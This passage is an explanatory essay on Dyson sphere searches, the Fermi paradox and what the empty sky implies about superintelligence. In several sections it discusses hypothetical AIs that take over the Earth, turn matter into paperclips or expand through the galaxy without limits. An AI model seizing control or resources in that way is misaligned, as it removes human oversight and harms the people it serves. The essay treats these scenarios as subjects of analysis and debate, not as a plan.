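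In 2024 Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Red dwarfs rarely give off steady radio waves, so the sources pointed to such galaxies. Sharper radio images in 2025 confirmed that the source near candidate G was the bright core of a galaxy more than 5 arcseconds from the star. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) then checked the other candidates against older images to test whether the infrared light came from the star's position.

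The clearest evidence came from the James Webb Space Telescope, which observed candidates D and E in 2025. A shell around either star would look less than about 0.01 arcseconds wide, so its glow would coincide with the star. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a separate galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. For candidate D, the star supplied about 80% of the light at 5.6 micrometres but only about 2% at 15 micrometres, and the galaxy supplied the rest. Neither star showed any sign of extra infrared light.

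| Candidate | Temperature of the supposed shell | Share of starlight captured | What follow-up found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source in line with the star, probably a galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Radio and infrared light from about 3 arcseconds away, very likely a galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Faint galaxy at the position of the infrared light |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
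| E | 180 K | 8% | Galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | 176 K | 17% | No clear sign of a galaxy yet |
| G | 100 K | 13% | Galaxy, confirmed by radio images |

Candidate F is still open, as are three weaker candidates that Korn and colleagues added later. Two of those three show slight signs of a background galaxy, while the third and F show none. The lack of a visible galaxy means little, because Ren and colleagues had found no obvious sign of one behind D or E in the older images either.

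Suazo and colleagues thought background galaxies were too rare. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 has a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that 60 is also unrealistic, since many of those galaxies would show up in visible light and the search would reject them. The dustiest galaxies would not show up in visible light, and nobody has yet counted the faint ones well enough to say how many coincidences to expect.

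### What the searches would miss

The 2024 search found no confirmed Dyson sphere among 5 million stars, but this doesn't mean that fewer than one star in 5 million has one. Suazo and colleagues wanted convincing candidates, so they discarded any star whose signal had a likely natural explanation, and they could have discarded some real Dyson spheres as a result. Their sample also included at most about one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars.

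The sample includes only stars that the Gaia satellite detected in visible light, so it would miss any star completely hidden by a shell. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that Webb could detect complete shells around red dwarfs and white dwarfs within about 330 light years. Their smooth spectrum could distinguish them from dust, which usually shows the marks of minerals such as silicates. But Webb observes only a tiny patch of sky at a time, so it is better for checking candidates than for finding them.

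Cold shells are even harder to find. At 22 micrometres, WISE's longest wavelength, a 30-kelvin shell would be nearly 40,000 times fainter than a 300-kelvin shell around the same star, although both give off the same total energy. IRAS observed at wavelengths up to 100 micrometres, but it was far less sensitive. A proposed space telescope called PRIMA could survey about a quarter of the sky in the 2030s at 24 to 45 micrometres, where shells between about 65 and 120 kelvins would be brightest. Searches could also miss very hot swarms close to a star, because the swarms would glow at wavelengths where the star is bright.

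Finally, a civilisation may simply use too little energy to be detected. All seven of the 2024 candidates seemed to capture at least 7% of their star's light. A civilisation around a star like the Sun could capture less than 5% and still use a hundred million times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which is nearly a trillion times as much as humanity uses. More efficient methods, such as reversible computing, would let it do even more computation before it became detectable.

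| Kind of computation | How well tested | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole galaxy behind an opaque screen | Excluded for about 3 million galaxies | Lacki's search of Planck data |
| Galaxy with over 85% of its starlight captured by warm shells | Excluded for about 100,000 galaxies | Ĝ survey |
| Galaxy with 50% to 85% captured by warm shells | Possible for at most 50 of those galaxies, but dust is likelier | Ĝ survey |
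| Galaxy with less than half captured | Weakly limited | Dust can produce as much infrared light |
| Warm shell around a single star | Weakly limited, with no confirmed case | IRAS searches and Project Hephaistos |
| Cold shells around stars | Almost untested | Too faint at WISE's wavelengths |
| Small or efficient machines that use under a few per cent of a star's light | Untested | Too faint for any of these searches |

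## What does the absence of visible computation imply about superintelligence?

Astronomers have ruled out fully enclosed galaxies over a large region of space, but a machine that used one per cent of a star's light would have escaped every search so far. People who draw conclusions about AI from astronomy mostly ignore such gaps and start from the fact that nobody has seen anything artificial. Even granting that starting point, they disagree about what it implies for superintelligence.

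### One silence, several conclusions

In *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post from about 2011, Alexander Kruel responds to people who fear a "paperclip maximiser", a hypothetical AI that is told to produce paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. Kruel notes that looking at the sky is the only way to get evidence about such machines without working on one. If life isn't unique to Earth, even one other technological civilisation in the observable universe should leave traces. Nobody sees "paper-clippers burning the cosmic commons", so Kruel suggests that AI with goals hostile or indifferent to people is not the most dangerous threat to humanity's survival.

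Another part of the same post weakens this inference. Kruel thinks that most AIs would stop on their own, because engineers able to build such a machine would be unlikely to forget to limit the time, space and energy it may use. If so, superintelligences could be common without being visible to us, and the absence of visible computation would be evidence only against AIs without such limits.

Stuart Armstrong drew a more careful conclusion in a short August 2014 post called *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. Armstrong argues that AI, once built, could "easily" colonise the universe, so the Great Filter must stop civilisations before they build it. If AI is easy to build, humanity may be about to build it, which leaves almost no time for a filter to act first. So either the filter is in humanity's past or AI is hard to build. Both could be true, and Armstrong does not choose between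 them.

Gregory Lewis had already described the same tension in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI is "unfriendly" AI). The more confident someone is that the filter lies ahead, the less confident they should be that an expanding AI is the main danger, and vice versa. Lewis also gives a case in which Kruel's conclusion fails. If a planet had one chance in 10^100 of producing intelligent life, and intelligent life had one chance in ten of surviving an intelligence explosion, the sky would be empty even though AI was extremely dangerous.

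The 2026 essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, by the LessWrong user Shmi, assumes that humanity is nothing special but drops the assumption that trends continue, and concludes that growth has an unknown limit. A reader objected that the choice of which assumption to drop is arbitrary, because the absence of visible galactic-scale computation is equally good evidence that other planets are less like Earth than Shmi assumes.

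The reader has the stronger argument. Humanity can be a typical civilisation even if civilisations are extremely rare, just as a lottery winner can be a typical winner even though few people win. Every civilisation finds that life on its own planet got through all the necessary steps, however unlikely they were. For this reason, Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, do not count humanity's existence as evidence about how often civilisations arise, though they add that the question is still open.

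### Is there a limit that stops everyone?

Shmi's limit of five to seven orders of magnitude above humanity's present energy use seems to be based on how much energy use has grown in human history. Astronomical searches don't establish a limit that low. A civilisation could use one per cent of the output of a star like the Sun, more than eleven orders of magnitude above humanity's use, and still go undetected.

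Even Shmi's limit would be very high. Five more orders of magnitude would bring energy use to about 2 × 10^18 watts, roughly ten times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That is enough to run 10^17 machines at the 20 watts a human brain uses, or more than ten million for every living person. Shmi's opponents fear that an AI will take over the Earth, which it could do with far less energy. Shmi replies that an AI that had taken over a planet would be unlikely to stop there. That may be true, but it is a claim about what AIs would want and doesn't follow from a limit on growth.

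The astronomer Robin Corbet makes a version of the same argument in his paper *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). He proposes that the dullest explanation is probably right, namely that the galaxy contains a modest number of civilisations, perhaps 100,000, and that all of them level off at technology somewhat better than humanity's, with no further leap as large as the discovery of electricity. In support, he cites signs that progress is already slowing, including the slowdown of Moore's law, the flattening growth of the fastest supercomputers and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979.

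This argument combines the hardware argument and the sky argument, and it has the weaknesses of both. Transistors are improving slowly, but the computing power available for AI has kept growing about 2.5-fold a year. The known physical limits on computation are also far too high to explain why nobody builds anything visible. Corbet therefore also has to rely on motives. Civilisations might fear that self-copying probes would turn on them, or grow bored after meeting a few others at the same level. Corbet admits that this may be the weakest part of the argument, since every civilisation has to make the same choice.

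The explanation has to hold for almost every civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord point out in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that it would hardly help explain the absence if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. With Corbet's 100,000 civilisations, that would leave 1,000. For there to be at least a 5% chance of seeing no visible expansion, each civilisation's chance of expanding visibly must be no more than about 3 in 100,000.

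*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that limited resources might prevent most civilisations from sustaining exponential growth. The usual argument assumes that such growth would spread civilisations through the galaxy, as it spread people over the Earth. But exponential growth uses up resources faster than they can be replaced, and on Earth it has often ended in collapse. Some human societies, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, don't grow exponentially. If the same holds elsewhere, the absence of visible civilisations implies only that no fast-growing one has lasted. There could still be many slow-growing civilisations, and many remains of those that collapsed.

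This is a good reason to expect fast growth to end, but a civilisation can cross a galaxy without growing fast. At one per cent of the speed of light, the journey takes about ten million years. To go from one star to a hundred billion in that time, a civilisation has to double the number of its settled stars 37 times, or once every 270,000 years, which is growth of only about 0.0003% a year. A civilisation that had been spreading for five billion years would have crossed the galaxy by now unless it had averaged less than 0.002% of the speed of light, slower than the New Horizons probe was moving when it passed Pluto. So the sustainability solution works only if civilisations collapse before their colonies found new ones, or stop expanding altogether. Either could happen to some civilisations, but it is harder to believe that one or the other happens to all of them.

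Such a limit would also allow much of an intelligence explosion, because it restricts only how much energy and material a civilisation uses, and better software gets more out of the same machines.

### How much should the silence change one's mind?

Verendel and Häggström start with the perhaps 10^22 planets in the observable universe that could support life. The chance that such a planet produces a civilisation like humanity's is p, and the chance that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe is q. The absence of any visible civilisation implies that p × q is tiny, but it doesn't show which of the two is small. Which one we should think is small depends on what we believed beforehand, and Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

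Let E be the claim that superintelligence is achievable and expands visibly. According to Bayes' rule,

odds on E after the silence = odds on E before × P(silence if E is true) ÷ P(silence if E is false).

Suppose that if E is false, nothing ever expands visibly, so silence is certain and the last term is 1. If E is true, silence is likely only if civilisations are so rare that none has come into view. If R is the prior probability of such rarity, the silence multiplies the odds on E by R.

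Someone who starts with a 50% probability for E has odds of 1. If they think there is a 50% chance that civilisations are that rare, the odds fall to 0.5 and the probability to about 33%. If they think the chance is 90%, the odds fall only to 0.9 and the probability to about 47%. The table gives some other starting points.

| Prior probability that civilisations are rare | E after the silence, if 50% before | E after the silence, if 90% before |
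|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 47% | 89% |
| 99% | 50% | 90% |

The silence also makes rarity more probable, raising it from 50% to 67% in the first case, where E also started at 50%. Shmi's argument amounts to setting R close to zero, so that the silence counts entirely against E.

Everything then depends on R, which requires civilisations to be very rare. Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* illustrates how rare. If one civilisation arose for every 10^10 stars, the observable universe would contain about 10^12 of them, and at least one would almost certainly have tried to colonise the Milky Way. If one arose for every 10^20 stars, there would be only about a hundred, and seeing none would not be very surprising.

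Nobody knows how likely life is to begin, so such extreme rarity is possible, even if it sounds far-fetched. Verendel and Häggström show that the conclusion depends heavily on how this ignorance is modelled. They split p into r, the chance that a suitable planet develops simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation. One way to model ignorance is to treat every value of r and s between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that r × s is below 10^-22 is then about 5 × 10^-21, so R is practically zero and the silence all but refutes E.

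But this choice is a strong assumption. It gives a probability of only 10^-50 to r being below 10^-50, although the first living thing might have needed a long molecule to assemble itself by chance. Verendel and Häggström also try a "log-uniform" prior, which gives every order of magnitude between 10^-100 and 1 the same probability. The chance that r × s is below 10^-22 is then about 98%, and a starting probability of 50% for E falls only to 49%. They say the lower limit of 10^-100 is arbitrary. With a limit of 10^-30 instead, that chance would be about 73%, and the probability of E would fall to 42%.

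The second kind of prior describes what we know about the origin of life much better than the first. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord reach a similar view with a different argument, and find that humanity being alone in the observable universe was never unlikely. In an online summary, Sandberg explains that seeing no alien civilizations changes the most uncertain estimates the most, which strengthens the case for rare life and an early filter. Someone who is much less sure about biology than about E should therefore mainly change their view of biology.

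### Where the calculation could go wrong

The calculation treats E and rarity as independent, and they may not be. Verendel and Häggström consider the possibility that some universes readily produce complexity of every kind and others do not. In a universe that does, life, intelligence and superintelligence would all arise easily. Learning that E is true would then make rarity less likely. If it lowered the probability of rarity from 50% to 30%, the silence would lower the probability of E from 50% to 23%, instead of to 33%.

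Assuming that silence is certain without E errs in the other direction, by overstating the evidence against E. A civilisation that never built superintelligence might still spread visibly through space. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some would do so where civilisations are common. Silence without E is then only 85% likely when R is 50%, and E falls to 37%. If civilisations always expanded whether or not they had superintelligence, the silence would be no evidence about superintelligence. One of Shmi's readers made essentially this point, noting that the sky shows no sign of civilisations that survived AI either.

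Imperfect searches also weaken the update. If R is 50% and astronomers had only a 50% chance of noticing a visible expansion, the probability of seeing none under E would be 75%, and the probability of E would fall to 43%. This matters less for the most extreme expansion, because a civilisation that had filled the Milky Way would probably have reached the Sun, where we would notice it without a telescope.

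The largest uncertainty is what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to the number of observers it implies in one's own situation. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, apply this principle to civilisations that could expand between galaxies. If few of them do, more empty space is left in which civilisations like humanity's can arise, so the principle favours a low chance of expansion, q. Under a wide range of assumptions, it divides the prior probability of each value of q by q. Someone who began with even odds between a q of 50% and 0.5% should end up 99% confident in the lower value.

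Anyone who accepts this principle should therefore think E much less likely than the table suggests. It is a controversial principle, though, and Olson and Ord acknowledge that there are reasons to be sceptical of it. Nor does it single out superintelligence. They show that if q is the product of several independent chances, such as surviving long enough and then choosing to expand, the principle lowers the estimate of each one. (In their model, a sky survey that finds nothing doesn't change the estimate of q any further.)

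### An explosion that stays at home

E claims both that civilisations can build superintelligence and that superintelligence expands visibly. The absence of visible computation is evidence against the two claims together, so it can lower the probability of the second while hardly affecting the first.

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence is 80% likely to be achievable, and 62.5% likely to expand visibly if it is achievable. The probability of E is then 50%, as before. The other 50% consists of a 30% chance that superintelligence is achievable but stays out of sight and a 20% chance that it isn't achievable.

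| | Before the silence | After, if rarity was 50% likely | After, if rarity was 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievable and expands visibly (E) | 50% | 33% | 47% |
| Achievable but stays out of sight | 30% | 40% | 32% |
| Not achievable | 20% | 27% | 21% |
| Achievable in total | 80% | 73% | 79% |

The probability that superintelligence is achievable falls by no more than seven percentage points in either case. The probability of a superintelligence that stays out of sight rises, because it is fully consistent with our seeing nothing. An intelligence explosion that ended with machines far more capable than people, running on the energy of one planet, belongs in that category.

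An intelligence explosion could grow a great deal without becoming visible across the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) describes a plan that SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced in March 2026 to make a terawatt's worth of AI chips a year and put most of them into orbit. The companies may never achieve this commercial ambition, but if they kept up that rate for a century and every chip kept working, the chips would still use less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Even Corbet, who doubts that AI will run away from its makers, says that if it did, it would affect "the virtual world far more significantly than the physical world".

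The argument is stronger for someone who is sure that any superintelligence would expand. For them, E is the same as the claim that superintelligence is achievable, so the full update applies to that claim. Many people most worried about AI are close to this position, because energy and matter are useful for almost any goal. They can still explain the absence of visible computation by saying that civilisations are rare.

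### A takeoff of a year or a century

The absence of visible galactic-scale computation provides almost no evidence about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. A takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, might last a year or a century. Haqq-Misra and Baum estimate that spreading through the galaxy would take between one million and 100 million years. If it took ten million years, a century would be only 0.001% of that time.

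The effect on the evidence is even smaller. Suppose that civilisations able to build superintelligence have appeared at a steady rate for five billion years, and that on average one expansion should be visible by now. If every takeoff lasts a century instead of a year, every expansion begins 99 years later. That shortens the five billion years by two parts in a hundred million, so seeing no expansions is about 1.00000002 times as likely if takeoffs are slow, which is too small a difference to justify changing anyone's opinion.

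People who model the spread of civilisations leave out takeoff speed for this reason. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) assume that if humanity gives rise to a visibly expanding civilisation, it will do so within roughly ten million years, which is 100,000 times as long as a century-long takeoff. A person can also expect both a slow takeoff and a vast expansion. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts a "soft takeoff" in which many parts of society change step by step, but it also predicts that an AI that gained control of the Earth would colonise the galaxy.

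The speed of an intelligence explosion might indirectly affect whether we would see its results. If a sudden explosion usually left a single AI with unlimited goals in charge, while a gradual one gave its makers time to set limits, sudden explosions would lead to visible expansion more often. The absence of visible expansion would then be slight evidence against sudden explosions. But this argument depends entirely on the link between speed and goals, and astronomical observations provide no evidence for that link.

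### Armstrong's choice in late 2026

When Armstrong wrote in 2014, it seemed plausible that AI was hard. In his argument, AI is "hard" if it takes long enough to develop that something could stop nearly every civilisation before it succeeds. For example, AI would be hard in this sense if it took two centuries longer than expected and most civilisations destroyed themselves in the meantime.

The idea that AI is hard to build has become less plausible. AI does a growing share of the research at AI companies, although it still falls short of skilled staff at many tasks. Such progress is much more likely if AI is easy to build than if it is hard. Corbet's 2025 remark that AI systems "appear far from" general intelligence already looks dated.

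Given Armstrong's premises, progress in AI is evidence that an early filter makes civilisations rare. If rare civilisations and hard AI each start with a probability of 50%, independently of each other, there are four equally likely combinations. The silence rules out common civilisations with easy AI, so the probability that civilisations are rare rises to 67%, as does the probability that AI is hard. If the progress since 2014 was, for example, five times as likely if AI is easy, the probability that AI is hard then falls to 29%, and the probability that civilisations are rare rises to 86%. Any factor above one would move the two probabilities in the same directions.

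This conclusion may not hold, because AI that can do research in an office may still be a long way from AI that can settle other stars. Ivliev calls the decisive step autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, a system of machines that can maintain and extend itself beyond its home planet with little help from living beings. On that view, a filter could still lie between today's AI and self-sufficient industry in space. But that gap may be short on a cosmic scale. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests ten years as a rough median for AI to spread through the economy, given that personal computers took about twenty. Building an industry in space would take much longer, but even a thousand years would leave little time for a filter that has to stop almost every civilization.

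Ivliev thinks that AI makes the cosmic silence more puzzling, because machines make travel between stars much easier. A 10-kilogram probe moving at one per cent of the speed of light has about 4.5 × 10^13 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. A civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to every star within 100 light years in about 10,000 years. One of Armstrong's readers doubted that anything could survive such a trip and copy itself on arrival. No one has built a machine that can do either, so this is still the best reason to doubt that AI would "easily" colonise the universe.

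Another reader suggested that civilisations might nearly always perish just before they build AI. A third replied that different civilisations would probably discover technologies in different orders, so a disaster that struck some just before AI would strike others after it. The closer humanity comes to superintelligence without such a disaster, the less time remains for one to happen first. If people do build superintelligence, and it proves not to be very difficult, then either civilisations are too rare or too distant for any to have come into view, or superintelligences seldom do anything that astronomers could see.

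## Could we be alone, or not yet reached?

The sky will look empty, however powerful AI can become, if hardly any civilisations exist or if light from other civilisations has not yet reached Earth. In either case, few if any civilisations would have had time to build superintelligence within view of our telescopes.

### Why a high average allows an empty galaxy

People who expect company in the Milky Way usually rely on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

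N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy that astronomers could detect. R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p is the share of stars with planets, and n_e is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. The term f_l is the share of habitable planets that develop life, f_i is the share of planets with life that develop intelligence, and f_c is the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable.

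Most authors estimate the number of civilizations in our galaxy by multiplying one best guess for each factor. Their answers range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two thirds are above 100. If the expected number were 100, the chance of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10^-44.

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this method creates the puzzle by treating guesses as facts. Suppose a biologist thinks it equally likely that life starts easily and the galaxy has 200 civilisations, or that life almost never starts and it has none. The average is 100, but there is a 50% chance that the galaxy has none.

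The same thing happens with less extreme uncertainty. Sandberg and colleagues give an example with nine factors, each anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Each factor averages 0.1, so on average one star in a billion has a civilisation, or 100 stars in a galaxy of 100 billion. But when they drew all nine factors at random many times, the galaxy was empty in 21% of the draws. A few low factors are enough to make the product tiny, and the average depends heavily on the rare draws in which nearly all the factors are high.

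The real uncertainty is much wider, mainly because nobody knows how life begins. It may need a rare mixture of chemicals in a thin film of water near a heat source, and we don't know how often such a mixture would produce something that copies itself. Sandberg and colleagues took one origin of life per habitable planet as their middle estimate, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That distribution gives a 42% chance that life begins on fewer than one habitable planet in ten billion.

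They ran the calculation once with published guesses and once with their own ranges. They then updated the second result on different kinds of evidence that nobody is out there.

| Basis of the estimate | Alone in the Milky Way | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined at random | 30% | 10% |
| Sandberg and colleagues' own ranges | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after finding no signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
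| The same, after the Ĝ survey of 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row assumes that civilisations settle the galaxy if they last long enough, so it can't be used as evidence that they would. The 38% is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the silence. Using it as the prior probability of rarity in Bayes' rule would lower a 50% belief in visibly expanding superintelligence to about 28%.

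The results depend on the width of the distribution for the origin of life, which is a judgement, but not much on where its middle lies. Moving the middle estimate up by ten orders of magnitude has only a minor effect, because the distribution extends much further down than that. Even with the most optimistic published guess for every other factor, there is a 32% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

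*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) objects that the calculation ignores the one civilisation known to exist. In its version, taking humanity into account lowers the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 48% to 32%, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. If life were as rare as the bottom of the distribution allows, even one civilisation in the observable universe would be very unlikely.

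This objection is weaker if the universe extends far beyond the part we can see, as it probably does, because even extremely rare events would then happen somewhere. How strong the objection is depends on whether humanity's existence is evidence about how often civilisations arise, which Verendel and Häggström considered an open question.

### Hard steps in evolution

Sandberg and colleagues base their argument on how little we know about life. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that Earth's history is itself evidence that intelligent life is rare. Humans appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life, although evolution seems to have nothing to do with how stars age. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than that, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the match between the two timescales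 would be a coincidence. Carter thought it more likely that evolution usually needs far more time than a star like the Sun provides. Intelligent life would then evolve on very few planets, and would tend to appear late on those.

Carter attributed the slowness to a few "hard steps", each taking longer on average than the time available. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 2^6, or 64, times as likely to complete them. Medical researchers have used the same formula since 1953 for cancer, which typically needs six or seven rare mutations in a single cell, and it fits the ages at which people develop the disease.

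On planets where every hard step succeeds, the steps come at roughly even intervals, however much they differ in difficulty, and about one more interval remains after the last step. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate the number of steps. Earth will be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in all, and complex life has about 1.1 billion of them left, which makes about five intervals, or four steps. Life seems to have begun within about 0.4 billion years, which would imply 12 or 13 steps. They use six as a middle value. Carter originally allowed at most two, because he thought life on Earth had another five billion years, but he revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

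*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. The five most popular candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. People suspect that these steps were hard because each seems to have happened only once, but the paper offers other explanations. An innovation may have evolved several times, with only one lineage surviving. The first species to evolve it may also have taken all the available space, or changed the planet so much that no other species could repeat the step. Life may have prevented a second origin of life by filling the air with oxygen, which would destroy the chemistry that produced the first.

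The small amoeba *Paulinella* shows how easily evidence could disappear. More than a billion years ago, complex cells turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ for photosynthesis. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but the ancestors of *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with half a million species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have learned of them.

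Mills and colleagues also offer an answer to Carter's question about why humans came so late. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth has reliably had that much for only the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals need far less, but Earth lacked even that for roughly the first half of its history. On this view, humans came late because the planet changed slowly, and evolution was quick once conditions allowed it.

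This weakens the evidence for hard steps without showing that the steps were easy. A lost lineage leaves no trace, so we can't tell whether it ever existed. Oxygen also can't explain the timing of the origin of life, the step about which Sandberg and colleagues are most uncertain. And if intelligent life has to wait for slow changes in a planet's air, many planets may change too slowly or never. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have refuted Carter's model. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) returns to the genetic code and language, which are close to the two steps that Carter first suggested. Telescopes may help settle part of the debate, because gases produced by life should be rare on Earth-like planets if life rarely begins.

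### Civilisations that arrive soon after their light

Hanson and colleagues begin with another puzzle, why humanity seems to be early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some of them by a factor of 2,000. If their planets can support advanced life, the hard-steps formula makes those planets far more likely to produce it. With six steps, a planet that has ten times as much time has a million times the chance. Nearly all advanced life should therefore appear long after today.

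The proposed explanation is that the universe will fill up, leaving no room for new civilisations to arise later. Hanson and colleagues define a "grabby" civilisation as one that expands steadily in all directions, visibly changes the regions it controls and keeps them unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. Civilisations like ours cannot arise in a region that a grabby one has taken, so they must appear before one arrives. Hanson and colleagues estimate each of their model's three parameters from something we can observe.

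| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How steeply the chance of a new grabby civilisation rises with time | Number of hard steps in Earth's history | Sixth power of time, with a range of 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | Humanity's date, treated as a typical starting date for one | About one per million galaxies |
| How fast they expand | No sign of them in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

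By these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. The second row assumes only that humanity might become grabby, and that our place and time are not unusual for a civilisation that does.

Civilisations could have taken over much of the universe without our seeing it, because we see distant regions as they were long ago. Suppose a civilisation sets out towards Earth from a billion light years away. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, its light arrives after a billion years. If its ships travel at half the speed of light, they arrive after two billion, so people on Earth could watch it approach for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light, they would have about 110 million years, and at 99% only ten million. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them,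 it’s too late*, calls this a tiny window in which a search could succeed.

The models in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (Olson, 2020) let us calculate how surprising an empty sky is at each expansion speed. For any moment in the past, light emitted then could have reached us by now from anywhere within a sphere around us. A civilisation that began expanding at that moment, at a fraction v of the speed of light, could have reached us only from within a smaller sphere, with v times the radius and v³ times the volume. We can see an expanding civilisation that has not yet arrived only if it began between the two spheres, a region that makes up a share 1 − v³ of the larger sphere's volume. That share is 27% at 90% of the speed of light, 88% at half the speed of light, and over 99% at a fifth.

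The reply therefore depends on very fast ships. Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny probes to nearby stars, aims for a fifth of the speed of light. If no civilisation can do much better, nearly every expansion should be visible to us long before it arrives. Hanson answers, in *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, that older civilisations would have had millions of years to improve on such designs, and that the high speed is an inference from the empty sky. But the sky would look the same if there were no grabby civilisations, so it supports that inference only if they exist.

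The model also assumes that we would notice a region under grabby control. Existing searches rule out such control only where collectors would take most of a galaxy's starlight. If grabby civilisations change their galaxies in subtler ways, we can't infer how fast they travel from the fact that we don't see them.

### Why is our own galaxy still free?

One of Aaronson's readers objected that fast expansion does not explain the emptiness of the Milky Way. A civilisation that began here a billion years ago would have filled the galaxy long ago, even with slow ships. Fast expansion can hide civilisations in galaxies hundreds of millions of light years away, but people who ask Fermi's question are usually asking about nearer stars.

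Hanson and colleagues explain the absence of visible civilisations mainly by their rarity. If one grabby civilisation appears per million galaxies, we should not expect another in ours. Under their hard-steps formula, few also appear early. If the chance that one has appeared grows with the sixth power of time, only 1/64 of the chance up to now fell in the first half of the universe's history. There is also a selection effect, because if another civilisation had taken over the Milky Way a billion years ago, humans would not have evolved to ask the question.

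The timing reply still requires expanding civilisations to be rare, but it makes the rarity reply easier to accept. If visible expansion were slow, expanding civilisations would have to be so rare that none had begun in almost all of the observable universe. If it is fast, one per million galaxies is rare enough. On Sandberg and colleagues' distribution, the chance that they are this rare is between the 38% for the universe and the 52% for the galaxy.

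In a universe like this, every civilisation could build superintelligence and every superintelligence could expand, but then civilisations of any kind would be very rare. Hanson and colleagues calculate that quiet civilisations must outnumber grabby ones by more than 10,000 to one for even one quiet civilisation to have existed in our galaxy before us. If quiet civilisations last a million years, the ratio must exceed ten million to one for one to be active in the galaxy now. Anyone who expects to find neighbours in the Milky Way should therefore think that civilisations hardly ever expand.

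The astronomer David Kipping doubts the whole model. He thinks that small, long-lived stars probably have no habitable planets, which would explain why we are not living around one in the distant future. This objection is serious because humanity's earliness is much less puzzling without those stars. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, up to a tenth of advanced life would appear by today, even with six hard steps, so we would be only slightly unusual. Kipping also suspects that there were no hard steps and that aggressive expansion doesn't happen. Hanson replies that the observable universe has some 10^24 stars, so if Kipping is right, the chance that a species like ours expands must be extremely small, which would be bad news for our future.

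### What can we infer from being here?

Observers like us can't exist in a region that a grabby civilisation has already taken, so the places from which observers see an empty sky are not a fair sample of the universe. The two main rules for correcting for this bias can lead to opposite conclusions.

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands tails and two if it lands heads, and you are one of the people created. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a reference class, which is a group of observers who actually exist. Every person created will find that they exist, whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads is still one half. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability of heads is two thirds, because heads creates twice as many people in your situation.

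Katja Grace applied the self-indication assumption to the Great Filter in a 2010 blog post, *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead*. She imagines three equally likely worlds, each with three planets. Life on a planet can pass through three stages, and humanity is in the middle one. One planet in each world reaches the last stage and spreads through space. The worlds differ only in how far life gets on the other two planets.

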